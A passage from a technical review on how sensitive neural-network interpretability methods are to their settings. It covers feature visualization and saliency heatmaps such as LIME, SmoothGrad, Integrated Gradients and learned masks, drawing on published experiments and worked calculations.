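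Nine starts can also miss a pattern. If a second pattern's basin covers 10% of the possible starting images, the probability that nine independent starts all miss it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

Several kinds of image can excite a unit even when searches from every starting point find the same one. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation only if the light and dark bands fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bands fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, every placement produces more than 80% of the maximum response, but one is slightly better than the rest, and four of six searches found it. A user would see a single striped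 image and wrongly conclude that the placement matters to this cell.

A ridge in the shape of a ring behaves in the same way. Let r be the distance from the origin and θ the angle in

a = 1 − (r − 1)² + 0.05 cos θ

The activation is at least 90% of its maximum everywhere on the ring r = 1, and the maximum is at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent from a nearby point takes about 20 steps to reach the ring and then moves slowly along it. If two searches start a quarter turn to either side of the maximum, each is still about 76 degrees away from it after 50 steps, so the results clearly differ, but after 1,000 steps both are within one degree of it and seem to confirm each other. Whether restarts agree may therefore depend on the number of steps, and the longer runs give less indication of how many inputs excite the unit.

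To find this hidden variety in VGG-19, another image classifier, Cadena and colleagues synthesized several images at once and added a term to the objective to make them differ. The term is λ times the smallest distance between any two images, measured in the activations of the preceding layer. For each unit, they used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its level without this term. Across the 256 units of one fairly early layer, the smallest distance grew by a factor of between 2 and 100. The same network with random weights allowed much less variety, so the network must have acquired this tolerance in training. The largest factors may partly reflect a small starting distance, since any increase looks huge when restarts all end at nearly the same image.

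This kind of variety can change what a person concludes. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit whose single optimized image has eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this. One of these photographs showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, because it pushes the images to differ. A diverse set may therefore exaggerate the variety that restarting the optimization fails to reveal.

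Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, measured how much the final activation depends on the starting point. Their method, XDream, is designed for living neurons, which provide no gradient. A generative network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 20 codes, combines and mutates those that excite the unit most, and repeats this for 500 generations. They tested XDream on units in image classifiers, using ten different random starting populations. The standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10% of its value. The resulting images differed in their individual pixels but had similar colours and shapes.

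This agreement is closer than Erhan and colleagues' result on larger patches would suggest, probably partly because the generative network can produce only certain kinds of image. The search therefore can't end in most of the noise patterns that are a problem with other methods.

Xiao and Kreiman also started from the 20 photographs that excited a unit most and from the 20 that excited it least. In an early layer, the choice between these sets made no difference to the final activation. In later layers, starting from the most exciting photographs led to somewhat higher final activations, so the search had probably not reached the best possible image within its 10,000 presentations. Ten random starts with similar final activations would not have revealed this.

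These tests provide little evidence about the effect of initialization scale. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step, which removed most of the influence that larger starting values could have had.

### Prepared starts

Szokalski and Modrzejewski worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise in stages from a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. They adjusted the latent to excite either one channel of a layer or one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

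One experiment compared a random start with a prepared one for six channels and six features. Each prepared start was an image the model generated while the chosen channel or feature was artificially strengthened, a technique known as steering. All twelve random starts ended in high-frequency noise. The prepared starts produced trees and hills for one channel, wood with a hollow in it for another, and flowers for a third.

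The starting image determined whether there was anything to interpret here. Parts of the final image may also come from the start rather than from the unit being visualized. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like structure in one weakly steered image, but unrelated channels produced the same house with the same random seed, so the house came from the seed. In another case, a feature produced clear human figures at two of the three stages they examined, but plain images that resembled the start at the third. Running unrelated units from the same seed is an easy way to check for this problem.

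Early layers seem easier to visualize. A version of the method with fewer constraints gave clear geometric and colour patterns for these layers with five different seeds. The gradient passes through fewer layers on its way back to the input, so it picks up less checkerboard noise.

### Step size and number of steps

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested four step sizes with four run lengths on two channels and two sparse autoencoder features. At a step size of 0.001, the smallest, the runs had not converged after 100 or 200 steps. At 0.05 and 0.1, they converged within 100 steps, but the images had visible high-frequency artifacts after 1,000 or 2,000 steps. A step size of 0.01 also produced a coherent image on one channel, but it took 1,000 steps.

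Most of this follows from Adam moving each variable by roughly the step size at every step. The step size times the number of steps is therefore a rough limit on how far any value in the latent can move. The table gives this product, with a label where Szokalski and Modrzejewski comment on the result for at least one channel or feature.

| Step size | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
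|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 (unfinished) | 0.2 (unfinished) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 10 (readable) | 20 |
| 0.05 | 5 (readable) | 10 (readable) | 50 (artifacts) | 100 (artifacts) |
| 0.1 | 10 (readable) | 20 | 100 (artifacts) | 200 (artifacts) |

Most values in the latent lie between −3 and 3. A search that can move each value by only 0.1 or 0.2 must return an image close to its starting image. With a limit of 5 to 10, it can move a value across most or all of the usual range. With a limit of 50 or more, values don't necessarily move that far, because the gradient changes sign and many steps cancel out. But such a search leaves plenty of time for fine detail, which builds up slowly because Szokalski and Modrzejewski weakened the high frequencies in the gradient.

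Step size and number of steps therefore act largely as a single setting, which works like the hidden penalty described in the previous section. A run of 100 steps at a step size of 0.05 gives readable images partly because it ends before the noise has grown.

These numbers do not carry over to other set-ups. Olah and colleagues also used Adam with a step size of 0.05, but they ran it for 2,560 steps (step size times number of steps was 128) and got clear images. They optimized weighted frequencies, so a change of 0.05 affects the image differently, and they started from noise, so they had no starting image to preserve. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the step size and run length before they tuned the random transformations and the penalties, so it is unclear whether 2,000 steps would still spoil the images with the final settings.

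More steps don't necessarily bring a synthesized image closer to the one being reconstructed, even when the objective keeps improving. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) reconstructed a known photograph from the output of a ResNet-50 layer, starting with random pixels and adjusting them until the layer's output matched its output for the photograph. In an untrained network, more steps brought the two outputs closer together but moved the image further from the photograph. Evidently, many different images give almost the same output. Badger found signs of this in the last block of the trained network as well.

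A synthesized image can also activate its target strongly and still be noise. One raw channel in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study normally has activations between 2.5 and 3.5. The search raised its activation to 11.7, but at two of the three stages the images were noise that varied with the seed. A sparse autoencoder feature with a normal maximum of 3 to 4 reached 10.6, and its images were clear and consistent. Both searches reached high activations, so a person had to look at the images to tell the results apart.

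Szokalski and Modrzejewski also chose their settings by eye, a practice whose dangers a later section discusses. They changed one group of settings at a time, compared the images for a handful of channels, and kept whatever looked best. For one feature, weak random transformations gave a muddy texture that resembled a crowd, while strong ones gave cables, which also appeared in the generated pictures that activated the feature. They think the stronger transformations helped the search escape a poor local maximum. But stronger transformations also change the objective, and the cables may simply be the better answer to the new one. Starting a search from the cable image with weak transformations would help separate the two explanations, since the cables should remain if they are also a good maximum of the old objective.

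### Settings for a new network or a new start

Researchers developed most of these defaults on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed comparable images from several classifiers for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), and found that GoogLeNet's settings didn't transfer well. The best number of steps and weight for the diversity term varied with the network and the layer, and in extreme cases between two units of the same layer. Using the same settings for every network would therefore have favoured some networks over others.

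They replaced the fixed number of steps and the fixed diversity weight with rules. The search runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops once the average size of the gradient over a long window is larger than in the window before, which suggests that the gradient is no longer shrinking. The program also looks for the largest diversity weight at which the synthesized images still excite the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. It multiplies the weight by ten until the images fail this test, then narrows down the value in six further steps. One batch of images takes 2 to 90 minutes.

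These rules have settings too, such as the minimum of 2,500 steps and the length of the window. They still make comparisons between networks fairer because every unit has to meet the same standard, whereas a fixed number of steps may be ample for one unit and far too few for another.

The right step size also depends on the starting image. *Feature Accentuation* describes searches that start from a photograph and exaggerate whatever in it excites a unit. A step size that works well from random noise can be too large for these searches. The first few steps move the image far from the photograph, and it never returns, even though the objective penalizes moving away. Similarly, in the previous section, a large first step carried a search into another basin. Adam probably makes the problem worse, because its first step is full-sized even where the gradient is tiny. The same jump does little harm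 to a search from noise, because the starting image has no recognizable content to lose.

The penalty weight also needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the result looks like that of an unpenalized search, and if it is too large, the photograph hardly changes. The useful range differed considerably between GoogLeNet and VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-19, but varied little between photographs. A user can therefore find a suitable weight once for each network and layer.

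### Comparisons of optimizers

There is much less evidence on the choice of optimizer. The gradient-based experiments of Cadena, Olah, Szokalski and their colleagues all used Adam, so they can't show what another optimizer would have produced for the same unit.

Xiao and Kreiman compared three optimizers that don't use the network's gradient: their genetic algorithm, a method that estimates the gradient by trying small random changes to the image code, and natural evolution strategies, which adjusts a distribution of codes. In two earlier layers of a classifier, all three reached similar activations. In later layers, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse. When they added random noise to the activations to imitate living neurons, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the others in every layer, and the gradient-estimating method often failed to find an image that produced a strong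 activation. The genetic algorithm also worked with a wide range of settings, except for extreme ones such as a population of one or no mutation.

This comparison measures only how strongly the final images excite the unit. A person might still give different descriptions of images that produce similar activations.

Different gradient-based optimizers may produce visibly different images. Olah and colleagues computed the direction of steepest ascent for one objective under several definitions of distance. When distance is the largest change in any pixel, the direction contains more fine detail than the ordinary gradient, and in the Fourier parameterization it contains less. Adam's first steps resemble the direction for the largest-change distance because they move almost every variable by the same amount. On raw pixels, Adam should therefore produce more fine noise than plain gradient ascent,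 at least early in the run. Olah and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they warn that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings.

### Stable images and natural inputs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, doubt that a synthesized image would explain how the network processes photographs, even if every start and every reasonable step size gave the same image. They examined units in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. If a synthesized image of a crocodile excites the crocodile unit for the same reasons as a photograph of one does, the two should also cause similar activations in the earlier layers.

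They measured this with Spearman rank correlation, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Synthesized images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class throughout the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In many of the layers before that rise, photographs of crocodiles were as similar to photographs of flowers or pizza as they were to the synthesized crocodile.

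In ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69%) never respond to any of the more than a million training photographs. Their synthesized images look just like those of other channels, so a synthesized image can suggest a function for a channel that contributes nothing when the network classifies those photographs.

*Feature Accentuation* starts each search from a photograph and uses a penalty to keep an early layer's activations close to those the photograph causes. In a test with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, the resulting images matched the typical activations of their class more closely than the photographs did. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary synthesized ones, even though the searches started from photographs.

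However, each image now explains a unit's response to only one photograph, and it can still mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized the score for "school bus", parts of the iguana turned into something like a bus, although the classifier had detected nothing bus-like in the original. They therefore recommend masking the result with a heatmap so that it shows only the regions where the original photograph already activates the unit.

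## How much do heatmaps over an input change with the method's settings?

Two heatmaps for the same photograph line up pixel by pixel, so they are easier to compare than two synthesized images, and researchers have measured their sensitivity more thoroughly. In a wide set of tests in 2020, Bansal and colleagues found that when they changed only the random seed, heatmaps from a learned mask for ResNet-50 had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.72, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.56 for LIME, which hides random parts of the image.

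### Four algorithms

Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask, introduced in the first section, is known as Meaningful Perturbation. In each iteration, the program blurs the photograph according to the current mask and computes the class probability plus the penalties. Adam then uses the gradient to adjust all the mask's cells. Each iteration starts from the previous one's mask, so an early difference between two runs can persist to the end.

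LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps for an image:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make N copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class probability f(z).
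4. Fit a linear model that predicts f(z) from a list z′ of ones and zeros, which records the superpixels that are visible in the copy.

The fit minimizes a weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and copies closer to the original count for more. The weights w are the explanation, usually restricted to the K most useful superpixels. Once a program has the copies, it can solve for w directly by least squares, so the seed affects the explanation only by determining which copies the program makes.

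SmoothGrad starts from the gradient of the class score S with respect to the pixels, which on its own gives a very noisy heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a pixel can fluctuate strongly between images that look identical to a person. They therefore average it over n copies of the photograph, each with random noise ε of standard deviation σ added:

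heatmap = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + ε)

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a straight line from a reference input x′, usually called the baseline, to the photograph x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line)

Integrated gradients addresses saturation, where the gradient at an input is 0 even though the input raised the score. For example, the gradient of S(x) = min(x, 1) is 0 at x = 3, although raising x from a baseline of 0 to 3 raises the score from 0 to 1. The method averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1. A program approximates this average with a limited number of points. With points at the midpoints of equal intervals, 2 points give 1.5, 10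 give 0.9 and 50 give 1.02. With a baseline of 2, the result is 0 for any number of points, because the gradient is 0 everywhere between 2 and 3.

| Method | Procedure | Settings that change the target | Settings that affect how close a run gets to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Iterates | Penalty weights, blur radius, mask resolution | Starting mask, seed, step size, iterations, optimizer |
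| LIME | Samples, then solves one linear fit | Superpixels, kernel width σ, limit K | Seed, number of copies |
| SmoothGrad | Samples and averages | Noise level σ | Seed, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages along a fixed line | Baseline | Number of points |

Of the three methods, only Meaningful Perturbation can get stuck in a poor optimum. Users can reduce the errors of LIME and SmoothGrad as far as their computing resources allow by using more perturbed copies of the input.

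### One setting at a time

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers recognised correctly. The classifiers were the ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and a robust version of each. The robust versions had been through adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify images that are altered slightly at every training step to mislead it. For each method, the researchers computed a reference heatmap, changed one setting while keeping the others fixed, and measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the reference.

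The supplementary materials for *SAM* give the average SSIM for five of these tests, along with the images on which the heatmaps changed most.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 | Worst image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask: seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| LIME: seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
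| Sliding patch: 29 pixels against 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Sliding patch: 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The sliding patch uses no search or random numbers, so its low scores in the fourth row have a different cause. Bansal and colleagues illustrate it with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank heatmap because hiding so little of the ball hardly affected the prediction. Each heatmap correctly shows the effect of covering parts of the image with a patch of that size, but the user has to choose a size without knowing how large the relevant object is.

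To test the mask's sensitivity to the random seed, Bansal and colleagues replaced the default starting mask, a centred circle, with random masks. They argue that the circle favours the centred objects common in ImageNet and may suit other datasets badly. The 0.72 therefore applies to runs that start from random masks. Runs that start from the circle will agree more, but only because they all start in the same place, so their agreement is little evidence of how many optima there are.

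The seed also affects the heatmaps' quality scores. One such score, Insertion, is the reverse of Deletion and measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels are restored to a blank image in order of importance. For LIME on ResNet-50, Insertion averaged 0.72, and its standard deviation across seeds for one image was typically 0.04. For the mask, the figures were 0.62 and 0.06. The error in locating the main object varied far more across seeds, averaging 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.19 for the mask. The choice of seed therefore matters much more when the heatmap is used to find where in the photograph the evidence lies than it does for Insertion.

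### Iterations and blur

Bansal and colleagues compared the heatmap after the default 300 iterations with the heatmaps after 10, 150 and 450. Measured by SSIM, heatmaps for robust classifiers were about 1.4 times as consistent as heatmaps for ordinary classifiers. The lowest SSIM for any image with ResNet-50 was 0.27.

In one example, a photograph of a studio couch, the loss on the robust ResNet-50 fell quickly, and both the loss and the mask settled after about 10 iterations. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the loss kept oscillating, with a peak around iteration 100. The mask looked stable at iterations 209, 379 and 409, but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. Stopping at iteration 309 instead of 300 could therefore have produced a visibly different mask, and running longer would not necessarily have helped, because the optimization was not converging.

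The step size may be part of the cause. With Adam and the default of 0.1, a cell can cross its whole range in about ten steps, so the robust network's mask settled almost as fast as the optimizer allows. On the ordinary network, these steps may be too large for the search to settle, as in the one-dimensional examples of the second section. The random shifts also make settling harder, because they change the loss slightly at every step even if the mask stays the same. Bansal and colleagues didn't vary the step size or the optimizer, so we can't use their results to separate these causes from a rugged objective. A run with a smaller or gradually shrinking step size would be a simple test.

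They also compared the default blur radius of 10 with radii of 5 and 30. As the radius grew, the heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became more scattered, while those for the robust one became smoother and more concentrated. The lowest SSIM on an ordinary ResNet-50 image was 0.09. How different the two networks look therefore depends on the blur radius, which is a setting of the method and not a property of either network.

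The blur radius is a setting of the objective, and Fong and Vedaldi had already found that the kind of alteration matters. When they replaced the removed regions with a constant colour, one mask introduced sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky instead of removing the pole the classifier had recognised. Combining constant colour, noise and blur produced a mask with elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. These masks lower the class score by exploiting weaknesses of the network, much like the noise patterns in activation maximization. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because it makes these artifacts less likely.

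### Dataset averages and single heatmaps

Bansal and colleagues also ranked the settings by how much they affect the quality scores. For the mask, they report that varying the number of iterations produced a standard deviation in the Insertion score 74 times as high as varying the seed did, and varying the blur radius produced one 16.6 times as high. These ratios are relative, so the seed could still have a meaningful effect on the score.

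The comparison, however, uses the standard deviation across seeds of the Insertion score averaged over all 1,735 images in the dataset. A new seed raises the score of some images and lowers that of others, so most of its effect cancels in the average. If the changes are independent from image to image, the standard deviation of the average is smaller than that of a single image by a factor of √1735, or about 42.

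Averaging over photographs removes much less of the change caused by varying the number of iterations. Ten iterations leave the mask unfinished on most photographs, so the scores tend to move in the same direction.

The supplementary materials include per-image figures, so the seed's effect can be seen before averaging over images. For a single image, the standard deviation of the Insertion score between seeds is 0.034 on average across the four classifiers. Dividing this by 42 gives about 0.0008 for the dataset average, and 74 times that is 0.06.

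| Setting of the mask method | Effect on the dataset average | Effect on a single heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0008 | 0.034 |
| Blur radius | 0.014 | at least 0.014 |
| Number of iterations | 0.06 | at least 0.06 |

The last column gives lower bounds for the blur radius and the iteration count because averaging can cancel changes but not create them. For a single heatmap, the iteration count therefore matters at least 1.8 times as much as the seed, though this bound is far below 74 times. The blur radius could matter more or less than the seed.

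The same correction applies to LIME, where changing the number of superpixels affected the average Insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. Dividing by 42 reduces this ratio to about 3.

This calculation assumes that a seed's effects on different photographs are independent, which may not hold exactly. If a given seed produces the same random starting mask for every photograph, some of its effect is common to all of them, and averaging does not remove that part. The factor for single heatmaps would then be higher than 1.8. The ratios also depend on the range of values tested. A sweep from 250 to 350 iterations would have produced a smaller effect than one that includes 10, whereas seeds have no such range.

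The relevant figure depends on how the heatmaps are used. A researcher who ranks two explanation methods by their average score over thousands of images can mostly ignore the seed but must keep the number of iterations fixed. Both settings have their full effect on the heatmap a doctor looks at for a single scan.

### Sampling noise in LIME and SmoothGrad

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the fit gives more weight to copies near the original. The average SSIM of 0.56 between seeds is hard to reconcile with that expectation. The weights don't make the draw of copies less random, and they even reduce the number that effectively contribute, because some copies get very little weight.

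The classifier is deterministic, so the noise must come from the linear model. Every sufficiently large set of copies would give the same weights if the class probability were a weighted sum of the visible superpixels, but superpixels interact. For example, hiding one eye of a dog may matter little unless the other eye is hidden too. The linear model can't represent these interactions, and the leftover error affects the weights differently for each set of copies.

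For a rough estimate, suppose each superpixel is visible in half of the copies, the leftover error has a standard deviation of r, and the distance weights are equal. The standard error of each weight is then about 2r/√N, where N is the number of copies, or 0.006 with r = 0.1 and 1,000 copies. If 50 superpixels share a total probability of at most 1, their average weight is at most 0.02. Two superpixels with true weights of 0.020 and 0.015 would come out in the wrong order in about 29% of runs with 1,000 copies and about 11% with 5,000.

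So the largest weights should be fairly stable and the many small ones should not. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, from ten LIME runs on each of 100 images with the same superpixels every time. For the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, the rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 means complete agreement, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Two variants of LIME, called LILI and LIME-G, scored 0.852 and 0.723. SSIM is a stricter test because it covers the entire heatmap, including all the small weights. Other measures can make LIME look more stable. Bansal and colleagues found a much higher similarity when they compared the edges in the heatmaps, probably because the superpixel boundaries are the same for every seed.

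Several later methods are meant to stabilize LIME. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) cites S-LIME, GLIME, the Bayesian variant BayLIME and a deterministic version, as well as a set of indices for measuring LIME's stability. A Bayesian fit combines the samples with prior expectations about the weights, which makes different runs agree more closely, much as a penalty does. A deterministic version removes the disagreement between runs. But ordinary LIME with a fixed seed also returns the same heatmap every time, so repeatability alone doesn't show that the weights are accurate. None of these methods determines how to divide the image into superpixels, which matters more than the seed by the calculation above.

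For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 noisy copies of the input, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured an average SSIM of only 0.64 on GoogLeNet between heatmaps made with 50 copies and with more. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so it is 14% of the spread of a single noisy gradient with 50 copies and 3.5% with 800. Differences of that size alter individual pixels without changing the overall impression, so both results can be right. They matter much more to someone who needs pixel-level precision than to someone who wants to know whether the network responded to a dog or a sofa.

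*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that averaging over more noisy copies doesn't remove SmoothGrad's sensitivity to the noise level σ, because σ determines the average that the method converges to. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on the Inception network, but the best level differed between images. Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps made with a σ of 0.2 to those made with 0.1 and 0.3, and the SSIM between heatmaps was 0.14 for the worst ResNet-50 image. *AdaptGrad* attributes part of the remaining noise to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, where the network's gradient has little to do with real photographs.

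Smilkov and colleagues also describe choices that the user makes after computing the gradients. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the user caps them, for example at the 99th percentile, the heatmap may look almost entirely black. The user can show positive and negative values separately or show only their absolute values. Multiplying the heatmap by the image makes it look sharper, but if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background will never be highlighted, however much the classifier relies on it. Integrated Gradients likewise gives zero attribution to every pixel that equals its baseline. A baseline of zero means black in raw pixel values but roughly the average colour of the dataset once the images are normalized.

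Settings vary between papers. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses library defaults to make the comparison fair, with 20 copies and a σ of 0.1 for SmoothGrad. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64 copies and a σ of 0.15, chosen by inspecting examples. Both configurations are reasonable, but differences between the two papers' heatmaps could come from the settings as well as from the networks.

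### Why robust classifiers give more stable heatmaps

In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the quality scores of individual heatmaps varied 2.4 times as much for ordinary classifiers as for robust ones, probably because adversarial training makes the network's gradient change more slowly from one image to the next. When they added faint random noise to a photograph, the Spearman correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust classifiers. SmoothGrad then has less noise to average out, and a mask search can follow a smoother gradient.

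The benefit is smaller or absent for methods that hide whole regions. LIME was somewhat more stable on the robust classifiers under SSIM, but not consistently under the other measures. When the patch size changed a lot, the sliding-patch method was less stable on the robust ResNet-50 (0.69) than on the ordinary one (0.82). This may be because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes spread over many pixels, not large local changes like a grey square.

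The robust ResNet-50 was less accurate than the ordinary one, classifying 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly compared with 76%. It is also a different network, so its stable heatmaps don't explain the decisions of the ordinary network that someone may already be using.

Training can promote stability in other ways. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards consistent heatmaps. On the transformer ViT-B/16, this raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 but slightly lowered accuracy. The score compares heatmaps before and after flipping the image, so it is unclear whether the heatmaps would also be less sensitive to the method's settings.

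Smoothing can make an ordinary network's heatmaps look misleadingly stable. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of SmoothGrad copies, the heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became more like the plain gradients of the robust one, with SSIM rising to as much as 1.4 times its earlier value. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, raised the average SSIM between the two networks' heatmaps from 0.24 to 0.38. A user who saw only the smoothed heatmaps might conclude that the two networks work alike, although the ordinary one is far easier to fool.

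### Masks with fewer free choices

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) introduced the fixed-area version of the mask method, mentioned in the first section, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They objected that penalty weights trade off class score, mask size and smoothness, which are in different units, so no particular trade-off has a clear meaning. They instead search for the mask of a given area that preserves the highest class score.

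To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask's values and compares them with an ideal list, which for an area of 10% is 90% zeros followed by 10% ones. The squared difference between the two lists enters the objective with a weight that starts at 300 and doubles twice during the run. This weight should have little effect on the result as long as it is large enough to hold the area nearly constant. The program constructs the mask to be smooth, so smoothness needs no penalty.

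The user doesn't have to choose a single area, because the program finds masks for areas between 5% and 80% of the image and reports the smallest one that keeps the class score at least as high as for the whole photograph. For 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, the score rose steadily with the area up to that point. This is also mild evidence that the search works well, since the program optimizes each area separately and a poor optimum at a larger area would often have made the score fall.

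Fong and colleagues write that these changes remove all tunable hyperparameters from the optimization problem. This is roughly true of the trade-offs in the objective, except for the strength of the blur, but the search still has a step size, momentum of 0.9, 1,600 iterations and a starting mask that preserves everything. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the new masks look more stable than the old ones. The numerical results are averages over three runs and many images, so, for the reason given above, they can't show how much a single mask varies.

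In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) restrict the mask much further, to the inside of a single closed curve described by its centre, average radius and a few waves that make it deviate from a circle. With five waves, the search adjusts 13 numbers instead of hundreds of cells. They started the search from nine points spread across a photograph, and every run ended around the same object with slightly different outlines. Changing the blur's standard deviation between 10 and 30 also made little difference.

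Part of this stability comes from using a single smooth curve, which can't become scattered or noisy. In the paper's tests, this restriction didn't reduce accuracy much. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, 78% of the highlighted area lay on the annotated object, compared with 81% for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues. On the COCO dataset, the new method did better, with 60% against 51%. But it can't follow an object with holes or deep indentations, and starting far from the relevant region still made the search slower and more likely to end in a local optimum.

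A user can also evaluate many masks instead of relying on one, as *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) recommends. The method RISE does this by averaging random masks, each weighted by the class score the network gives the masked input. Masks that exploit a weakness of the network tend to differ, so they largely cancel in the average, while masks that cover real evidence tend to agree. RISE replaces the optimization error with sampling error, which the user can reduce by drawing more masks.

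### Step size

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, provide one of the few tests of step size for heatmaps. Their method starts from the photograph and changes it to lower the score of its class:

x ← x − η∇S(x) / max|∇S(x)|

The heatmap shows how much each pixel has changed by the last step, after some blurring. Each step divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the most affected pixel value moves by exactly η every time. The default η is 1/255, which is one level of brightness, and the default number of steps is 500.

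At the default step size, a single step gave a coarse heatmap that often missed the object. The heatmaps sharpened quickly and became stable between about 75 and 200 steps. Beyond 300 steps, the main change was more highlighting in the background. This suggests that the default of 500 steps, which comes from an earlier method for attacking classifiers, is more than necessary.

When the step size was varied over 100 steps, small step sizes gave smooth but faint heatmaps, moderately larger ones gave more contrast, and very large ones added some noise to the background. The main regions stayed the same throughout.

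As with the synthesized images in the previous section, the step size and the number of steps act largely as one setting, because their product limits how far a pixel value can move. Anyone comparing two networks with this method should therefore keep the product fixed, not just the number of steps.

Zhang and Günther judged these heatmaps by eye and give no similarity scores, so we can't compare the heatmaps' sensitivity with that of Meaningful Perturbation. In *MACD* (2026), a learned mask helps a model answer questions about videos. Raising the mask's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 60.1%. The individual masks could still have changed a lot even though average accuracy changed little, for the same reason that the seed hardly affected Bansal and colleagues' dataset averages.

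### Vision transformers

Bansal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, as did Zhang and Günther. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and update each token using information from all the others. Karimzadeh and colleagues applied their contour method to a transformer, DINO ViT-B/16, but their stability tests consist of a handful of examples and a convergence check on ten images.

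Transformers also add choices to methods that seemed to have none. Grad-CAM, for example, combines the feature maps of a convolutional network's last layers, weighted by their gradients, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Bansal and colleagues count such methods as free of hyperparameters in principle. But a transformer has no obvious counterpart to those feature maps, so the user has more to decide. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists the decisions, including which internal representation and layer to use, how to treat the special token that collects information for the classification, and how to combine the parallel attention heads. Depending on these choices, the heatmap may pick out the object, emphasize its surroundings, spread over the whole image or go nearly blank. Papers often don't report the choices, so a difference between two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM"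 may come from the networks or from the procedure.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. Grad-CAM-type methods were not very robust on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information from layer to layer, consistently gave stable heatmaps but located objects poorly. The benchmark doesn't compare different settings of one method, so it doesn't show whether a learned mask on a transformer would settle within ten steps or keep oscillating.

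## What happens when importance is assigned to training examples or internal connections?

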